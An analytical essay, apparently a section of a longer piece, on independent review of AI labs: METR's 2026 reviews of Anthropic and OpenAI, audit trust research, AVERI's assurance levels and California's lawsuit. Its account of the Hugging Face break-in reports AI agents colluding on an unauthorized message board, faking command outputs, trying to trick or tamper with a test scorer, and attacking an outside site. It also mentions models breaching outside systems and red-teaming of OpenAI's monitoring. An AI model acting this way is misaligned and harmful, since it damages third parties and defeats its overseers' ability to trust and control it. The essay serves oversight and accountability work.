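Even telling people about an audit doesn't reliably increase trust. Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues surveyed 2,000 Americans about a hypothetical presidential election for *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* (2023). Participants who learned that an audit had confirmed the result were no more confident in it than those told nothing about an audit. Those who also learned the size of the error were slightly more confident that the right candidate had won, but the increase was about the same for an error of 1% as for one of 0.02%.

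Jaffe and colleagues also asked participants which of two counties had the more reliable result, and varied the details of each county's audit. Publishing the findings made the most difference. Outside contractors also inspired more confidence than election officials did, but mainly among Republicans and independents. Democrats trusted contractors less, probably because Republican politicians had hired outsiders to re-examine the 2020 results in Arizona and Wisconsin, which made even auditors independent of the election office look partisan.

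Presenting an audit clearly also helps build trust. In 2024, researchers showed more than 6,000 Americans either a visual summary of one jurisdiction's election audit or, for comparison, a graphic about recycling. The Elections Group's *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence* reports that every version of the summary raised confidence in that jurisdiction's elections, and that explaining the process worked better than giving the results. Confidence in elections elsewhere did not rise. If people react to AI audits the same way, a lab that submits to a good audit could gain trust without raising trust in its competitors.

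But the participants in these experiments could not tell whether an auditor was honest. They responded to what they could see, such as who did the work and whether the findings were public. The auditors under Gujarat's old system were also outsiders, with official certificates and a standard report form, and more than a quarter of their readings were false. People in the business knew not to rely on them, but an ordinary resident who saw only the certificate and the form would have had no reason to be suspicious.

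## METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the best-known outside reviewer of AI labs, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Unlike Gujarat's auditors, who depended on the factories they inspected for their fees, METR takes no fees from the companies it examines. In 2026 it told outsiders several things about Anthropic and OpenAI that the companies hadn't disclosed. But it needed the companies' consent to examine them, and it sometimes had to leave out the evidence for its conclusions.

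### Who pays METR and who lets it in

METR gets nearly all its money from donors. Those it lists include the Audacious Project (a funding program housed at TED), the Pew and Packard charities, and the British government's AI Security Institute. It also has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised about $71 million in commitments, according to its *Updates*.

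METR has not accepted money from AI companies, and it now refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once described it as open to donations from individual lab employees, though not from senior decision-makers, and named this as one of its conflicting incentives. It still has another, because AI companies give it a large amount of free use of their models, which it needs for both research and evaluations, and a company that fell out with METR could end that access.

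METR is therefore close to being an independent intermediary in terms of pay. It falls short on access because no law gives its staff a right to enter a lab. Its freedom to publish has varied between reviews.

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment involving several companies, METR acknowledged that it relies on good working relationships with companies and that this influenced the pilot's design. For example, participants had a "silent exit option", which presumably let a company drop out without the public hearing about it. However, METR sent participants a draft a week before publication as notice and did not ask for their approval.

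### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment that was supposed to be isolated from the others, and had to capture a "flag" by breaking into a program. On July 8, after deciding it couldn't solve its task legitimately, one agent set up an unauthorized message board on one of OpenAI's internal systems. More than 50 agents posted there within a few hours, and they soon found a general way to cheat. One agent later found login details for Hugging Face, and hundreds of others joined it in attacking the site.

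OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and received about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning. On August 26 they published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), in which they counted roughly 1,200 agents that had used the message board to help each other cheat and 700 that had joined the attack.

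OpenAI wrote its own report, partly informed by the investigation. Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed both reports and was disappointed with OpenAI's, which contained one important new fact and some sensible plans but left most of the questions that mattered unanswered. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the outside report far more revealing.

It mainly added an account of what the agents were trying to do. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, the agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. They had read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that the scorer would fail anyone who obviously cheated, so they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent faked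 a command's output, although every fake the investigators saw was an obvious trial run. The agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive people.

This is useful to outsiders because agents that attack to get a good score call for different remedies from agents that attack to harm humans. It isn't very comforting, since the agents did real damage in pursuit of the score. But nobody could have worked out their motives from the outside, and outsiders would have had little reason to believe OpenAI if it alone had declared those motives mostly harmless.

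The investigators' agreement with OpenAI limited them to studying the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration. They did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion spread, or whether the company's investigation and planned fixes were adequate. Nearly all their data came from July 7 to 13. OpenAI has since disclosed that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after July 13. METR did not check those statements or anything in OpenAI's report, which it had not seen before publication.

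Mowshowitz's main complaint about OpenAI's report was that it contained little reflection on the company's decisions and safety culture. METR couldn't supply that reflection, because the terms of the investigation allowed it to explain the agents' conduct but not the company's.

### A qualified agreement with Anthropic

Two months later METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). The report used eight claims to argue that misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, was unlikely to lead to catastrophe. Among other things, Anthropic argued that its models probably weren't hiding any strong abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment it hadn't noticed was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. The report also included Claude's review of the assessment, though Claude is not an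 independent reviewer of its own alignment.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) based this judgment mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and METR wasn't confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

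Summarizing this as "outside reviewers agree that Anthropic's risk is low" would be accurate but misleading. A model that isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe is fairly safe even if its training went badly and nobody is watching it closely. That reassurance disappears as models improve, and Anthropic is trying to improve them as fast as it thinks it safely can. Safety will then depend on the safeguards and training, which METR found less convincing.

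METR had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public report, however carefully, would therefore probably have overestimated the monitoring.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They didn't rerun any tests or search the company's records, so they could judge Anthropic's argument but had to trust its evidence.

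Anthropic also had the right to redact or veto any or all of the review, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments, and none altered its conclusions. This is modest evidence in Anthropic's favor, because a company with more to hide would have been more tempted to block such an unflattering review.

Vetoes still reduce how much outsiders can learn from favorable reviews. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab is careful, and a reviewer would approve of 90% of careful labs and 30% of careless ones. After one favorable review, the chance becomes

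(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.30) = 0.27 / 0.48 ≈ 56%.

Now suppose that labs quietly commission three independent reviews and block any bad ones. A careless lab will have at least one favorable review to publish unless all three go against it, so the probability is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A careful lab will almost certainly have one. When outsiders see a favorable review, the chance that the lab is careful rises only to

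(0.30 × 0.999) / (0.30 × 0.999 + 0.70 × 0.657) ≈ 39%.

The numbers are invented, and nothing suggests that Anthropic shopped around like this. But outsiders can rule it out only if they know how many reviews a company has commissioned, or if the company can't suppress the results.

### A test of OpenAI's monitoring

OpenAI uses an internal system to monitor its AI agents for signs of misalignment. From July 21 to August 11, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research tested it. They had access to OpenAI's code, the monitoring system's settings and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the exercise as a pilot. Its main product was a 61-page report for OpenAI's research and security staff. METR released a public account on October 22.

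The testers found gaps in the monitoring, and OpenAI has since widened its coverage, as it explained in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The company also said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards. METR hasn't evaluated that claim, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026). Some of the improvements were already under way when the exercise began, so METR's work didn't prompt all of them.

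This kind of review is easier to check than a judgment about overall risk, because a tester either gets past a monitor or doesn't, and the company's engineers can repeat the attempt. Outsiders can't, and for security reasons they probably shouldn't get full instructions.

### The terms of the three reviews

| | Hugging Face break-in | Anthropic's misalignment section | OpenAI's monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
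| Who chose the reviewer | OpenAI and METR, by agreement | Anthropic engaged METR | OpenAI and METR, as a pilot |
| Who paid METR | Its donors | Its donors | Its donors |
| Access | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts, conversations with staff | The internal version of the risk report | Three weeks with code, settings, documents and staff |
| Control of publication | OpenAI could redact; METR reported no important redactions beyond those it noted | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither | The full report went to OpenAI; METR published a separate account |
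| What changed afterwards | OpenAI used the findings in its own report and promised better supervision and incident response | Anthropic had already agreed to deeper access for later reviews | OpenAI widened its coverage and announced fixes |

In each review, the company under review had a say in choosing the reviewer, and no regulator or court did. But METR didn't need a fee from the company, so it avoided the most obvious fault in the Gujarat system.

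The last row shows what happened next, but METR didn't necessarily cause it. OpenAI had its own reasons to improve its supervision after the embarrassing break-in, and would probably have made many of the changes anyway.

A clearer example of a review's effect comes from Anthropic, whose models had got into outside computer systems during tests. The company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and in July reported three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it discovered that its search had missed a set containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR hadn't yet detected anything when staff found the mistake, which they did because they had to prepare the records for an outside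 reviewer.

METR's reviews have also led a company to revise its published case. In May, METR (2026) issued two versions of its review of another section of Anthropic's February risk report. The second accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report, and METR promised to update the review again if Anthropic's final wording affected its opinion. Readers could therefore see whether the criticism had made any difference.

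### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside review of its risk reports only in some circumstances. When the company introduced the requirement in February, it promised to choose experts without major conflicts of interest, give them reports with few or no redactions, and have them publicly review its reasoning and decisions. It said that its models didn't yet require such a review, but that it had begun trial reviews anyway.

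The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to approve reviewers makes it harder for executives to pick a friendly one, though random assignment would make it harder still. Anthropic could also rewrite its promise of review, as it did with its promise to pause.

Anthropic has so far gone further than its first trials. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese press that the team has six people, who have company computers, a workspace, and almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto the team's risk analysis. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with several other organizations, including Hugging Face.

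### AVERI's four levels

People who hear "METR reviewed it" could easily imagine the same thing whether METR spent six days on one question or had a team inside the company for months. To address this, Miles Brundage's nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. The levels appear in *Frontier AI Auditing*, the 2026 paper that also recommended moving away from payment by the audited company.

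At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. This roughly matches the best existing practice. At level 2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine the company as a whole as well as its models. The higher levels move toward continuous checking. Level 4 should remain reliable even if the company is trying to deceive its auditors, and would be strong enough to support a treaty between rival states. AVERI proposed level 1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

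By these descriptions, METR's review of the misalignment section belongs near the bottom of the scale, because it relied on a single document from Anthropic. The team now inside Anthropic could reach level 2. No review of an AI company has come near level 4, so all of METR's conclusions assume that the companies didn't lie outright or hide important records. That assumption is probably safe for now, but it will become less safe if an honest answer could force a company to stop selling its best model.

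A published level would help the public, who won't read a page of details about access. But people might mistake it for a safety rating, even though an auditor could do excellent work at level 3 and conclude that the company is dangerous.

### A small and friendly field

The writer SE Gyges doesn't think METR can restrain Anthropic at all. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, whom a bank can't remove for asking questions it dislikes. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

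Gyges is right that METR has no authority to inspect a company against its will or to stop it from releasing a model, and METR itself has tried to dispel the idea that it officially oversees the labs. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, though, METR could say publicly that it had lost access, and Anthropic would be under pressure to explain why, having just praised the importance of independent evaluators. This gives Anthropic a reason not to end the arrangement, but probably not a strong enough one if the alternative were a truly damaging finding.

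Gyges questions METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also shares a research center with some lab employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had dated or lived with the people they were auditing would generally have to step aside, and suspects that the same rules would often require METR to do so.

People also move between the organizations. METR's staff list now includes Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team weeks before the October review, and Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation while at Redwood. METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. Disclosure lets readers discount a judgment, but they can't easily tell by how much, because a reviewer might be gentle with old friends or unusually harsh to seem fair.

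It would be hard to quickly find better-qualified reviewers who have no personal ties to the labs. METR lists 27 technical staff apart from its leaders, and much of their value comes from knowing how labs work. A reviewer who had never met an AI researcher would have no friendships that could bias the review, but might not know which records to ask for. METR now has plenty of money to train more people, but it competes for them with companies that pay extremely well. METR staff have also argued that companies' unwillingness to share information holds back this kind of work more than a shortage of evaluators does.

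METR has published findings that embarrassed both companies, which suggests that its friendships haven't made it lenient. But readers can't compare these findings with what a reviewer without such ties would have written, and they can't know whether METR softened or withheld any criticisms.

### Judgments without the evidence

On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first high-access study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could remove confidential information but couldn't veto the conclusions. The evaluators said they could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

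That is a legitimate reason. If a lab found a way to double the speed of research, publishing it would make the race worse. Evaluators can also lose secrets. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

METR addresses the problem by disclosing that material was redacted. It had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had removed material and whether any finding depended significantly on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A careful reader can therefore see where the argument rests on trust. This is much better than a silent redaction, which would leave readers thinking they had seen all the evidence.

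But readers still can't check the redacted evidence, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Honest experts can disagree about such evidence, so an outsider would want to know how a second team would interpret it.

Even so, the same project showed that an outsider can reveal differences between a lab's public and private accounts. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a large speedup from AI, but one below a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic was less certain, admitting that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

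Anthropic's public statement wasn't false. The company's central estimate was just under two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the statement left out the company's doubt, just as British ministers left out theirs when they declared beef safe. Readers learned of Anthropic's doubt because someone who had seen both versions was allowed to mention it.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks the field needs more than trusted judges. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) worried that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies puts "the cart before the horse". An accountant can check a company's books against a settled standard, but AI companies don't make standardized safety claims that anyone could cleanly prove or disprove. Researchers also have no agreed method for measuring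 whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies do publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra argued that people can't develop proper standards if they have to rely on opaque judgments, so companies should publish the evidence itself wherever possible.

This seems right, at least for evidence that wouldn't help competitors or criminals. Specialists could then argue over the same material, and some would find mistakes. The public wouldn't read it, but would benefit from the argument. For evidence that has to stay secret, a company could let two teams review it independently and publish their conclusions. If the teams disagreed, outsiders would at least learn that the evidence was open to dispute.

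Policymakers are in a better position than the public because they can ask follow-up questions. On September 30, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face break-in. Senators can also demand answers from the companies, which METR cannot do.

### California goes to court

A state can investigate OpenAI without the company's permission. On November 16 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. METR had agreed not to examine those safeguards, among other subjects.

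OpenAI can't choose the judge, and it can't end the case if it dislikes where the questions are leading. If the case goes ahead, California's lawyers can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, with penalties for lying. In Elon Musk's lawsuit, Mira Murati's testimony about Sam Altman was much more specific than anything OpenAI had volunteered.

Courts also have weaknesses as a source of information. California's claims are still allegations, and its lawyers will select evidence that helps them win, as Musk's did. Lawsuits are slow and usually start after something has gone wrong. METR published its investigation about six weeks after the attack, while a trial might be years away, and by then the models in question will be obsolete.

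The two methods can help each other. METR's report gave the public, and presumably California's lawyers, a detailed account of what the agents did. The possibility of a lawsuit may make companies more willing to invite evaluators, since they could point to the review as a sign of good faith. It could also make them less willing, if their lawyers advise them that anything METR writes may be used as evidence against them.

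Even a successful case might not give outsiders the full story. Judges can seal documents that contain trade secrets, and OpenAI and California could settle before anyone testifies.
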